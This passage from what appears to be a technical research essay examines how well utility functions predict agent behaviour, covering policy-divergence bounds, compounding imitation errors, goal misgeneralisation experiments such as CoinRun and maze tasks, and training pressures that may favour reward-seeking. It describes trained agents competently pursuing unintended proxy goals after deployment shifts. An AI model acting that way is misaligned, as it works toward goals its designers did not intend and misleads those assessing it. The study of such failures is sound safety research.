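| States in which they act differently | 2.6% | 0.25% |
| Choices on A's path where B would act differently | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Choices A makes in states that B never reaches | 90.9% | 99.0% |

Alex Flint, another commenter, doubted that any distance between policies would track behaviour, because flipping the sign of one crucial parameter in a neural network could change everything it does. adamShimi answered that the distance compares what the policies do in each state, not their internal parameters. That is a fair answer, but a version of Flint's problem remains because, as the fork shows, changing what a policy does in one state can change nearly everything that happens.

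### How far the visits can drift apart

A bound from reinforcement learning limits this effect. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted to guarantee that a small change to a policy during training wouldn't ruin its performance. For that they needed to know how much a change in policy can alter where the system goes. Write d for the visit distribution of the old policy over states, d′ for that of the new one, and γ for the discount factor. Let D(s) be half the sum of the differences between the two policies' action probabilities in state s, so that D(s) is 0 if they act alike there and 1 if they never take the same action. Then

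Σₛ |d′(s) − d(s)| ≤ (2γ / (1 − γ)) × E_d [ D(s) ]

The left side is 0 if both policies visit each state with the same frequency and 2 if they visit no states in common. The expectation on the right weights each state by how often the *old* policy visits it, so a disagreement in a state that the old policy never reaches has no effect on the expectation.

The proof starts with a single move, where a disagreement of D(s) can redirect at most D(s) of the probability to other states and so change the distribution by at most 2 × D(s). This change can last for the rest of the run, whose discounted length is at most 1/(1 − γ). The bound is the product of these two limits, multiplied by γ because the effect starts one step late.

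If the mice never leave their regions, the fork reaches this limit exactly. The start state has weight 1 − γ, and the mice disagree there completely, so the average disagreement is 1 − γ and the right side is 2γ. The left side is also 2γ, because mouse A's distribution puts weight γ on L and mouse B's puts the same weight on R. At γ = 0.9 the average disagreement is only 0.1, but the distributions differ by 1.8 out of a possible 2. No better bound of this form is possible without further assumptions about the environment.

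With γ = 0.99, which gives weight to roughly the next hundred steps, an average disagreement of 1% allows a difference of 1.98, so the bound is almost uninformative. Achiam and colleagues note that the bound implies steep penalties when γ is close to 1, and that training steps small enough to satisfy them might be too small to be useful. Their algorithm instead limits the average KL divergence between successive policies. A limit of 0.01 nats still allows an average disagreement of up to 7%, so in the worst case one update could send a system to entirely different states and give it an entirely different MEG score. Achiam and colleagues also report that such updates usually improve performance in practice, which suggests that the worst case is uncommon.

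### How small disagreements compound

At the fork, the policies disagree on only one choice, but small disagreements spread over many choices can also lead two policies into different situations. If two policies have a 1% chance of acting differently at each step, independently of earlier steps, the chance that they act differently at least once within 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. On average, 37 of the 100 steps come at or after the first difference. If the two runs never reach the same situation again after that, more than a third of each policy's behaviour is in situations that the other didn't reach.

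Researchers have studied this most closely in imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert from recordings, so the two policies are the expert's and the copy's. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors compound because the copy's actions determine which situations it faces next. If the copy errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert encounters, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, its extra loss over T steps is at most T²ε. Without compounding, the extra loss would be about Tε. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the upper limit is 100 with compounding, compared with about 1 without it.

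Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the extra loss can actually grow with the square of the number of steps, T. In one of their examples, a system learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but later has to predict from its own previous answer. At an error rate of 1%, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps. The fork is an even more extreme case. The average disagreement along mouse A's path is 1/11 over 11 choices, so T²ε = 11, and all 11 choices do differ, either in the action or in the state where the mouse makes it.

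The outcome is much better if a system can recover from its mistakes. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε is the error rate in the situations the *copy* gets into, the extra loss over T steps is at most uTε. When the expert can get back on track within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. Their training method, DAgger, records what the expert would do in the states the copy reaches, so the copy can learn what to do after its own mistakes.

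#### When errors come in clusters

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed that long tasks aren't always harder to imitate. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, they proved that an imitator trained with the logarithmic score needs no more demonstrations for a long task than for a short one if the total reward has a fixed range, the imitator uses the same parameters at every step, and it can represent the expert's policy. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance didn't get worse as tasks got longer. Their results for text generation were less clear.

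This is compatible with the T²ε bound, which Foster and colleagues accept as correct for a given error rate per step. They analyse whole runs instead, and the same average error rate can affect very different numbers of runs. Suppose two policies disagree on 1% of all choices in runs of 100 steps. If the disagreements are independent, the policies differ in 63% of runs. If each run contains exactly one disagreement, they differ in every run. If all the disagreements fall in one run out of a hundred, in which the policies disagree at every step, they differ in only 1% of runs.

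MEG also uses the logarithmic score and adds it up over whole runs, so its total already includes the effect of compounding. If a system always acts the same way in an environment without chance events, and the prediction falls x nats per run short of a perfect score, then a simulation based on that prediction reproduces the system's whole run with probability exp(−x). A 99% prediction at each of 100 steps falls short by 1.005 nats, so exp(−1.005), or 37%, of simulated runs never diverge from the real one. For mouse A, the cheese prediction scores 6.93 out of 7.62 nats. The missing 0.69 comes from the fork, where half of the simulated mice go into the wrong region. To predict where a system will end up, an observer needs to know the size of the shortfall as well as the percentage of the maximum.

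For predictions from utility functions, the most important condition is probably that the imitator can represent the expert's policy. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found in experiments that imitation errors grew strongly with task length, and suggests that the main cause is a mismatch between the expert and the policies available to the imitator, more than a shortage of data. Once the utility function is fixed, a soft-optimal policy has only one adjustable number, so it will often fail to match the expert's policy.

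#### Continuous actions

Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous quantities, such as the force a robot applies. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die away on their own, whereas in discrete settings it grows at most polynomially. They consider two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations don't reveal which system the imitator is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both but wouldn't match the expert, and an imitator that matches the expert closely will destabilise one of the systems.

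The result applies to copies that respond smoothly to the state and use no randomness, or only randomness that doesn't depend on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that more complex policies can avoid exponential growth in error, as can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings avoids it. Rounding the actions to a finite list doesn't remove the problem entirely. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), the error still generally grows at least in proportion to the length of the task, and the rounding adds its own error.

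*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple setting in which an error can double at every step. A deviation in position carries over to the next position and also changes the next action, which can add a second deviation of the same size. At that rate, a one-millimetre deviation would exceed a metre after ten steps.

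Lazzati and colleagues also report an experiment that parallels the fork example. In one simulated task, a robot arm must move down to a drawer, grasp the handle and pull. The human demonstrators pause at the handle before changing direction. Lazzati and colleagues compared a policy that uses the current camera image with one that uses an earlier image. On a recorded demonstration, the two predicted the human's actions about equally well, except around step 80, where the pause occurs. The current image doesn't show how long the arm has been waiting, so a policy that uses only that image starts to move with some probability at each step. When this policy controlled the robot, it left the demonstrated path at the pause, got into unfamiliar states and performed poorly.

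Across 90 such tasks, the policy using the current image succeeded 69% of the time and the one using earlier images succeeded 94% of the time. Differences in prediction error didn't explain this gap well. On several tasks, the current-image policy had almost the same prediction error as a policy that plans several actions at once, but succeeded far less often. So average accuracy on recorded behaviour was a poor predictor of what the policies did when they acted on their own.

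#### Language model agents

Agents built on language models choose from discrete options, so the exponential results don't apply to them directly, but their mistakes can persist for a different reason. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how small early errors, such as a wrong column in a table or a mistaken diagnosis, remain in an agent's working material, and the agent then builds on them as if they were correct.

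Recovery from errors seems to be uncommon, at least in small models. In a preliminary experiment, *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on two sets of multi-step tasks and used a stronger model to find its errors. Between 79% and 96% of runs contained at least one error, and the agent later recovered from only 19% of its erroneous steps. Larger models may do better. Errors are also an imperfect stand-in for disagreements between two policies, since two agents can take different routes and both succeed.

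The 63% figure assumes that disagreements are independent, which is doubtful for these agents. *World Model Science* (2026) finds that their errors are correlated over time and occur in cascades of limited size. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, calls independent errors a useful null model, not a confirmed law. It suggests that runs tend to either go well or fail catastrophically, and that researchers can't yet predict which. If so, fewer runs diverge than the 63% figure implies, but those that do may end up very far from the rest.

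### Evidence and dispositions

MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't necessarily mean there is no goal. If MEG measures evidence for a goal, 0 is the right score for mouse B. Anyone watching it sees ten coin tosses per run, as they would with a mouse that tosses a coin everywhere. It also gets five pieces of cheese on average, the same as a random mouse.

Mouse B's choice at the fork even counts against its wanting cheese. Given how it behaves, it would get ten pieces in L and only five in R, so a mouse that wanted cheese and knew its own habits would enter L. MEG doesn't capture this because the soft-optimal policy uses the same β in both regions, which makes them equally good under that policy.

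The objection is that MEG's definition takes a whole policy as its input, and mouse B's policy includes turning right every time in L, yet the score gives the 19 states in L a weight of zero. If a rockfall blocks the path to R, or a little more training reverses the choice at the fork, mouse B will take all the cheese in L. Its score will rise from 0 to 6.93 without any change in how it would act in the other 38 states. Someone assessing whether a system is safe to deploy would want to know about that disposition in advance, and a score of 0 does not reveal it.

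How serious this is depends on what data the observer has. If the observer has only recordings of mouse B, no scoring method could do better, because the recordings would be the same whatever the mouse would do in L. The score covers only mouse B's behaviour in R, so it would be a mistake to conclude from it that mouse B has no goal. Mouse A's high score calls for the same caution, because mouse A would wander aimlessly in R.

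An observer who has the policy, or who can place the mouse in L, doesn't have to weight states by how often the mouse visits them. If each mouse is started in each region, both score 6.93 in L and 0 in R. The observer still has to decide how to combine the two scores. Joe Collman, commenting on adamShimi's proposal, suggested judging a system by the environment in which it looks least directed at the goal, and by that rule both mice would score 0. An equal-weight average would give both 3.47.

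## How the wrong goal can predict behaviour until conditions change

At the fork, the mouse's own choice took it into situations where nobody had tested the prediction. A change in the environment can do the same even if the mouse's policy does not change. If the observer's prediction rests on a spurious goal, how badly it fails after the change depends on whether the observer refits it in the new conditions.

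### A mouse that follows a light

Suppose a lamp lights one side of the small grid where the mouse chooses between left and right, and the mouse always goes to the lit side. The cheese is on that side with probability r. An observer compares two utility functions, "wants the light" and "wants the cheese". The first gives +1 if the mouse reaches the light and −1 if it doesn't, and the second does the same for the cheese.

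"Wants the light" predicts every move correctly at infinite β, so its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is log 2, or 0.69 nats, whatever the value of r. The mouse gets the cheese in a fraction r of trials, so the best prediction from "wants the cheese" is that it gets the cheese with probability r. The MEG for "wants the cheese" is therefore log 2 − H(r), where H is again the entropy of a two-way choice.

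When r changes, the observer can respond in two ways. *Re-scoring* means fitting β, or the utility function as well, afresh on the new distribution. MEG works like this, because its definition takes the best β for whatever distribution the observer is looking at. A *frozen prediction* keeps the utility function and β from the old distribution. If the observer fitted "wants the cheese" at r = 0.99, then β is ½ log 99 = 2.30 and the prediction is always a 99% chance of going to the cheese. In an environment with another value of r, its average advantage over a coin toss is

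r × log 0.99 + (1 − r) × log 0.01 + log 2

| r | "Wants the light" | "Wants the cheese", re-scored | "Wants the cheese", frozen at r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | −1.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.37 | −3.45 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −3.91 |

At r = 0.5, the position of the cheese is unrelated to where the mouse goes, and re-scoring gives 0. The frozen prediction does 1.61 nats worse than a coin toss, because the mouse misses the cheese in half the trials and each miss has a log-probability of −4.61. The frozen prediction becomes worse than a coin toss once r drops below about 0.85.

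At r = 0 the mouse never gets the cheese, yet the re-scored value is back at 0.69, because MEG is as high for acting against a goal as for pursuing it. An observer who measured MEG at r = 1 and again at r = 0 would get the same score for cheese and might conclude that the mouse was still pursuing it. The observer could catch the mistake by checking the fitted β, which goes from plus infinity to minus infinity, or the signed score, which would be −0.69. At r = 0 the frozen prediction does 3.91 nats worse than a coin toss.

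Re-scoring measures how closely the mouse's behaviour in the new environment is related to the cheese. The frozen prediction tests whether what the observer learned in the old environment still holds in the new one. Someone who must decide whether to deploy a system before seeing it in its new environment can use only frozen predictions.

The better the wrong goal fitted at first, the worse its frozen prediction can do later. If r falls to 0, a prediction fitted at r = 0.9 does 1.61 nats worse than a coin toss, and one fitted at r = 0.999 does 6.21 nats worse. An observer who expects a shift can limit the damage by lowering β. Predicting the cheese with probability 0.9 instead of 0.99 raises the loss by only 0.07 nats per trial while r stays at 0.99, and lowers it by 2.30 nats per trial if r falls to 0.

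### How long the difference can stay hidden

If *r* is exactly 1, the two utility functions predict the same behaviour in every trial, so we can't tell them apart however many trials we run. The same is true of any mixture that gives *a* points for the light and *b* points for the cheese, as long as *a* + *b* is positive. Which of *a* and *b* is larger affects the prediction only when the light and the cheese are on opposite sides.

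At r = 0.99 disagreements occur, but an observer may not see one. The chance of no disagreement in n trials is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 trials and 0.7% for 500. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement, an observer needs 299 trials at r = 0.99 and 2,995 at r = 0.999.

If an agent behaves as "wants the cheese" predicts in all 100 trials an observer has seen, the best-fitting β for that goal is infinite. If the observer then keeps that prediction fixed, the first miss has a predicted probability of zero and the log score drops to minus infinity. A standard precaution is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. The predicted probability of success is then 101/102, and a miss has a log-probability of −4.62.

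The rare trials in which the two goals predict different behaviour also provide almost all of the evidence. One hypothesis is "wants the light" at infinite β, and the other is "wants the cheese" at a 99% chance of success. A trial with the light over the cheese favours the first hypothesis by 0.01 nats, and a trial in which the mouse leaves the cheese for the light favours it by 4.61 nats. One trial of the second kind therefore provides as much evidence as about 460 of the first.

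"Wants the light" predicts the mouse's behaviour under every change in r, but it could still be a spurious goal. If the lamp also gives off heat, the mouse may be looking for warmth, and testing it with a cold lamp would distinguish the two goals. A utility function that predicts behaviour under one family of shifts may fail under another.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Trained agents behave like this mouse. *Goal misgeneralisation* is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations outside training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Paul Christiano distinguished two kinds of failure in 2018. In a benign failure, the system is no longer capable in the new situation, while in a malign one it is still capable but works towards something else. Lauro Langosco, Rohin Shah and their respective colleagues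 introduced the term "goal misgeneralisation" in 2022, with examples of the malign kind in reinforcement learning.

Langosco and colleagues' best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, agents tended to run past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. In another task, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Only the chests give reward, but agents that had trained where keys were scarce kept gathering keys they could not use.

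The reward was correct in both tasks, because it was always given for coins or chests. Shah and colleagues summarise the problem in their paper's subtitle, "Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals". Even an observer who knows the exact reward function can't tell from it alone which utility function will predict the trained agent's behaviour in new conditions.

### How rare the telling situations can be

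The early demonstrations mostly used training environments in which the same behaviour always achieved both goals, as with the light and the cheese at r = 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what happens when the two goals occasionally require different behaviour during training. They call the unintended goal the *proxy goal* and describe the environment as a collection of levels, such as mazes with different layouts. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than a set amount of the true reward.

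The definition deliberately treats the two goals differently, because it depends on whether training in a level gives the agent any reason not to pursue the proxy goal. Training in a non-distinguishing level never does. A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* is a change from training, where distinguishing levels make up a small share α, to deployment, where they make up a larger share. If the designer wants the mouse to seek cheese and the proxy goal is to seek light, α is 1 − r.

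Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which aims for the highest average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Real training stops somewhat short of the optimum. If it returns some policy within ε of the best average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is no larger than ε, then one of the policies it could return is fully optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and does badly on the true one. With a reward of 1 for cheese and r = 0.99, following the light earns 0.99 out of a possible 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can therefore produce the light-following mouse, which gets nothing if the light is always on the wrong side in deployment. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

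The proposed remedy is to change the training objective to *minimax regret*. A policy's *regret* in a level is the gap between its reward and the best reward any policy could get there. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to keep even that regret low. The light-following mouse has a regret of 1 when the light is away from the cheese, so the adversary would always separate the two.

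The second theorem states that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best true reward in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. If the agent can see which level it is in, a single policy can be optimal in all of them, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of zero has at most ε regret in every level, and so in any mixture of levels. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen. It also requires the reward to be correct in rare levels, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may get it wrong.

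#### The maze experiments

They tested both kinds of training in three maze tasks. The share of distinguishing mazes in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and they also tested 0% and 100% for comparison. After training, they measured the average reward on 256 distinguishing mazes. In the keys-and-chests task, the training mazes mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests.

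| Task | Rewarded goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing mazes that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary mazes and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing mazes, so they hadn't simply become incompetent. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in a version of CoinRun, so the threshold evidently depends on the task. Training for much longer lowered it only slightly in Cheese on a Dish.

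In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training didn't correct the wrong goal when 1% of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner, but an observer watching 500 of those mazes would almost certainly have seen at least one. An observer can therefore catch a wrong goal from cases that are too rare to affect the average reward enough for training to correct it.

Two of the training methods approximated the minimax regret objective. *Prioritised level replay* stores mazes in which the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on them repeatedly. *ACCEL* also randomly edits these mazes to produce similar ones. In most cases both methods trained on distinguishing mazes much more often than those mazes came up by themselves. In Cheese in the Corner, all versions of the two methods produced agents that went for the cheese when the share was 1%, and some did so at lower shares.

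The results depended on how well the method could estimate regret. When an algorithm worked out the best possible reward in each maze exactly, ACCEL succeeded in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. Without such an algorithm, the method has to estimate the best possible reward from the highest reward the agent has achieved in the maze. In Keys and Chests, this version of ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing mazes, so the agent seldom gets a high reward there by luck, and the method underestimates its regret.

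The methods in their standard form failed when the share of distinguishing mazes was zero, because ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even from a share of zero. In effect, the method then creates the missing evidence itself, but the designer can arrange this only if the simulator can produce distinguishing mazes.

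Neither "wants the cheese" nor "wants the corner" would predict how some agents behave across a whole maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze from Cheese in the Corner, moved the cheese to 122 positions, and tested one agent from each training set-up. Agents trained with a better method or a larger share of distinguishing mazes reached the cheese in more of the positions. The agents in between went for the cheese in some positions and not in others.

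### Coherent preferences outside training

These experiments compare two goals that the experimenters chose in advance. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked a more open question about what trained agents prefer when they meet objects they have never had to choose between. The agent sees an image of a maze of 8 by 8 squares, containing objects with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. It gets +1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for each move that doesn't reach it, and a run lasts at most 200 moves.

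Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each, using three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, chosen from the eight red or black objects. This gave 96 two-stage agents, or 108 agents including the original 12. For the rest of the study, they added 190 agents that had trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze at some stage, for a total of 298.

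Brown and Young tested the agents with 24 objects, including a new colour and two new shapes, which make 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent through 100 mazes with each pair and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither. Nothing in training required the resulting preferences to be consistent, so an agent could have preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses.

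To test for consistency, they gave each object a single score per agent and let the difference in scores determine the choice:

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

This is the soft-optimal rule for two options, with β absorbed into the scale of the scores. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Averaged over all 298 agents, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairs. This excludes near-ties, where the agent chose the two objects at rates less than ten percentage points apart.

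So a utility function can predict these agents well in mazes unlike any they trained in. But the scores were based on the agents' choices in those new mazes, which in the light example corresponds to the observer re-scoring the agent in the new environment. Each object appears in 23 pairs, so a prediction about a cross and a ring draws on many other choices that the same agent made about crosses and rings under the same conditions. A frozen prediction would have to come from the training mazes, where an agent trained with only one object in the maze shows only that it prefers this object to nothing.

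#### What the agents preferred

The agents' preferences depended on more than the last training goal. Shape generally mattered more than colour, which fits earlier findings about the type of image-processing network the agents used. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. The designer had rewarded both agents for reaching a single object without specifying which of its features should count.

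Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, although neither feature had earned any reward in the second stage. The two-stage agents as a group showed the same pattern.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more afterwards and learned less about the second goal's new features. An agent trained on another red object and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is probably because an agent already drawn to red will reach the red cross and collect the reward without responding to its shape. Some of the training curves support this explanation, showing no drop in performance when the new goal had a feature the agent was already drawn to. Brown and Young compare the effect to *blocking*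 in animal conditioning, where an animal that has learned to expect food after one signal learns little about a second signal presented with it.

The order of training can matter when the goals share a feature. The cross shape was often much less likely to count if it was part of the second goal rather than the first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

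An observer who watched two such agents reach the red cross at the end of training could easily describe both as wanting red crosses, but that description would be wrong about at least one of them in other settings. Finding that their later choices were coherent wouldn't correct the error, because a preference for anything red is just as coherent as a preference for crosses.

### Predicting preferences from training history

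Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences from the list of training goals alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, which determine a value for each of the four colours and six shapes. The value of an object is the value of its colour plus that of its shape, and reaching no object has a value of 0. The method then simulates training by repeatedly adjusting the ten numbers in the direction that makes the simulated agent more likely to reach its goal.

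Without a second object in the training maze, the result has a simple form. Training on a goal g raises the value of g to a fixed level 1/τ, where τ says how far short of perfection the agents tend to fall. The value of any other object x changes in proportion to its similarity to g:

new value of x = old value of x + (1/τ − old value of g) × K(x, g) / K(g, g)

K measures the similarity between objects as the network learns about them. It also reflects how quickly the agents learn each feature, so the cross contributes much more to it than black does. Brown and Young estimated K, τ and a common starting point from the agents' choices, fitting 57 numbers in total for all 298 agents.

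In an example using the published estimates, the red cross starts with a value of −1.38 and the red diamond with −1.76. Both are below the fixed level of 1.43, so the simulated agent tends to ignore them. Training on the red cross raises its value by 2.82. The red diamond gains 29% of that amount because it is also red, and ends at −0.94.

If the agent trains on the red diamond first, that object reaches 1.43 and pulls the red cross up to −0.04. Training on the red cross then has to raise its value by only 1.47, and the red diamond again gains 29% of the increase, which takes it to 1.86. The same formula gives the values of other objects and the result of the opposite order:

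| Object | Trained on red cross only | Red diamond, then red cross | Red cross, then red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.43 | 1.43 | 2.43 |
| Red diamond | −0.94 | 1.86 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | 0.57 | −0.79 | 0.18 |
| Blue diamond | −1.80 | −0.36 | −0.81 |

The agents in the first two columns give the red cross the same value. In a maze that contains only a red cross, the method predicts that each will reach it 81% of the time. In a maze with a blue cross and a red diamond, it predicts opposite preferences. In runs that reach one of the objects, the first agent should choose the blue cross 82% of the time, and the second should choose the red diamond 93% of the time. The second agent should even prefer the red diamond, its old goal, to the red cross it trained on most recently. These are predictions from the fitted model, not measured choices, but they agree with the measured patterns,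 in which early values last and agents learn only weakly about the second shape.

Brown and Young measured the accuracy of the method by the average number of nats lost compared with a perfect forecast of the three outcomes (either object or neither). They also tested simpler versions:

| Prediction | Loss when fitted on all agents | Loss on two-stage agents when fitted on one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
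| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the goals | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Using only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for all outcomes | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 | not applicable |

The right-hand column shows the harder test, because the method had to predict the effects of a second training stage without data from one. Its loss was about half that of predicting equal chances. The method also worked when Brown and Young fitted it on agents trained without a second object in the maze and tested it on agents trained with one.

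Using only the last goal makes the predictions clearly worse, so the earlier goal matters. Ignoring the order makes them only slightly worse, and Brown and Young conclude that order explains a fairly small part of the variation, though they add that their method may not fully capture its effect. Order matters a great deal in the worked example, but the average covers many pairs of goals with nothing in common.

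Watching an agent choose is still a better guide to its preferences than knowing its history. When only the choice between the two objects counts, the method identifies the preferred one 79% of the time, compared with 90% for scores fitted to the agent's own choices on other pairs. The method also needs choices from many similar agents before it can predict those of a new one. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one family of mazes, and trained each agent only once. How well the method would work for a system with a long and varied training history is unknown.

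### When several goals earn the same reward

If several goals earn the same reward throughout training, the reward alone can't determine which one the agent will learn. Brown and Young's results suggest that this depends on which features the network learns fastest and on what it learned before. How common each tendency is when reinforcement learning starts may also matter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares an AI model's behaviour before and after reinforcement learning. How common a behaviour was beforehand helped to predict how common it would be afterwards, but reinforcement learning could change its frequency dramatically. The predictions improved when they also accounted for how much more reward the behaviour earned than the alternatives.

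According to the report's formula, each batch of training raises the logarithm of a behaviour's weight in proportion to the share of runs that contain it, multiplied by its average advantage in reward. Suppose one goal drives 20% of a system's runs, another drives 10%, and both earn the same reward. If the formula holds, the logarithm of the more common goal's weight grows twice as much per batch, so its lead widens even though the rewards are equal. This assumes that training can reinforce the two goals separately, for instance because the model's written reasoning mentions one or the other before it acts.

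Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents Teun van der Weij and colleagues' Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for such effects. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. Its stated aim is to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can act on the cause. The framework is relevant to goals that earn exactly the same reward, but it doesn't settle which one will prevail, because such goals may differ only in how common they were at the start or how easily the network learns them.

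Training might favour the pursuit of reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL*, an online post, uses a toy mathematical model to study when training would favour reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A plausible reason is that a habit suited to one environment may earn no extra reward in the others, whereas reasoning about what will earn reward can help in all of them. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it was very rare at the start, but the rarer it was, the more varied the training must be.

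This complicates the case for varied training. Variety helped in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes because some mazes gave no reward for going to the corner and some gave none for going to the dish. An agent that simply wanted reward would have gone to the cheese in every maze. As long as the reward stayed with the cheese, no choice of mazes would have distinguished this agent from one that wanted the cheese.

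## What observed behaviour can and cannot reveal about the utility function

An observer could never tell an agent that wants cheese from one that wants reward by collecting more data from mazes where the reward stays with the cheese. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that several utility functions often fit the same behaviour equally well, even if the observer has unlimited data. They add that this ambiguity does no harm if all of these functions give the same answer in the intended use. When that use is predicting behaviour, the functions usually agree while the environment stays the same, but often disagree once it changes.

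### Swapping the effects of two actions

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between action *a*, which leads to a goal state, and action *b*, which leads to an empty state. It always takes *a*. One observer concludes that the agent values the goal state, and another that it values doing *a*. At infinite β, both utility functions predict every choice and so get the maximum score of 0.69 nats per choice.

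Someone then changes the environment so that *b* leads to the goal state and *a* to the empty state. The hypothesis that the agent values the goal state now predicts *b*, while the hypothesis that it values doing *a* still predicts *a*. The observers could not have determined from the earlier record which prediction would fail.

The agent may also value both things. Let g be the utility of the goal state and h the utility of doing *a*. Before the swap, *a* is worth g + h more than *b*, and after it h − g more. Under the soft-optimal rule, the logarithm of the odds of taking *a* is β times this difference:

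before: log [P(a) / P(b)] = β(g + h)

after: log [P(a) / P(b)] = β(h − g)

If the agent takes *a* 90% of the time before the swap, then β(g + h) = log 9 = 2.20, and every pair of values for g and h that satisfies this equation fits the behaviour perfectly. At β = 1, the pair g = 0 and h = 2.2 predicts that the agent will still take *a* 90% of the time after the swap. The pair g = 2.2 and h = 0 predicts 10%, and the pair g = 10 and h = −7.8 predicts that the agent will almost never take *a*.

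### Sources of ambiguity

The most extreme case is a constant utility, which is consistent with any behaviour. If every step is worth c, every policy has a total discounted utility of c / (1 − γ), so every policy is optimal. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of utility functions for which a given policy is optimal, and this set always includes the constants. Under the soft-optimal rule, a constant utility can explain only uniformly random choice, because equal utilities predict equal probabilities.

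Adding a constant to any utility function leaves behaviour unchanged, and so does a more general change called *potential shaping*. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and change the utility of moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

u′(s, a, s′) = u(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. When summed, they cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run started. The same cancellation happens from any later state, so the values of all the actions in a state shift by the same amount, and neither an optimal nor a soft-optimal agent would choose differently.

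For example, suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or stop at a halfway point. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −100 at the halfway point, the utilities are:

| | Original utility | After potential shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Going straight there | 1 | 1 |
| Going to the halfway point | 0 | −90 |
| Going on from the halfway point | 2 | 102 |
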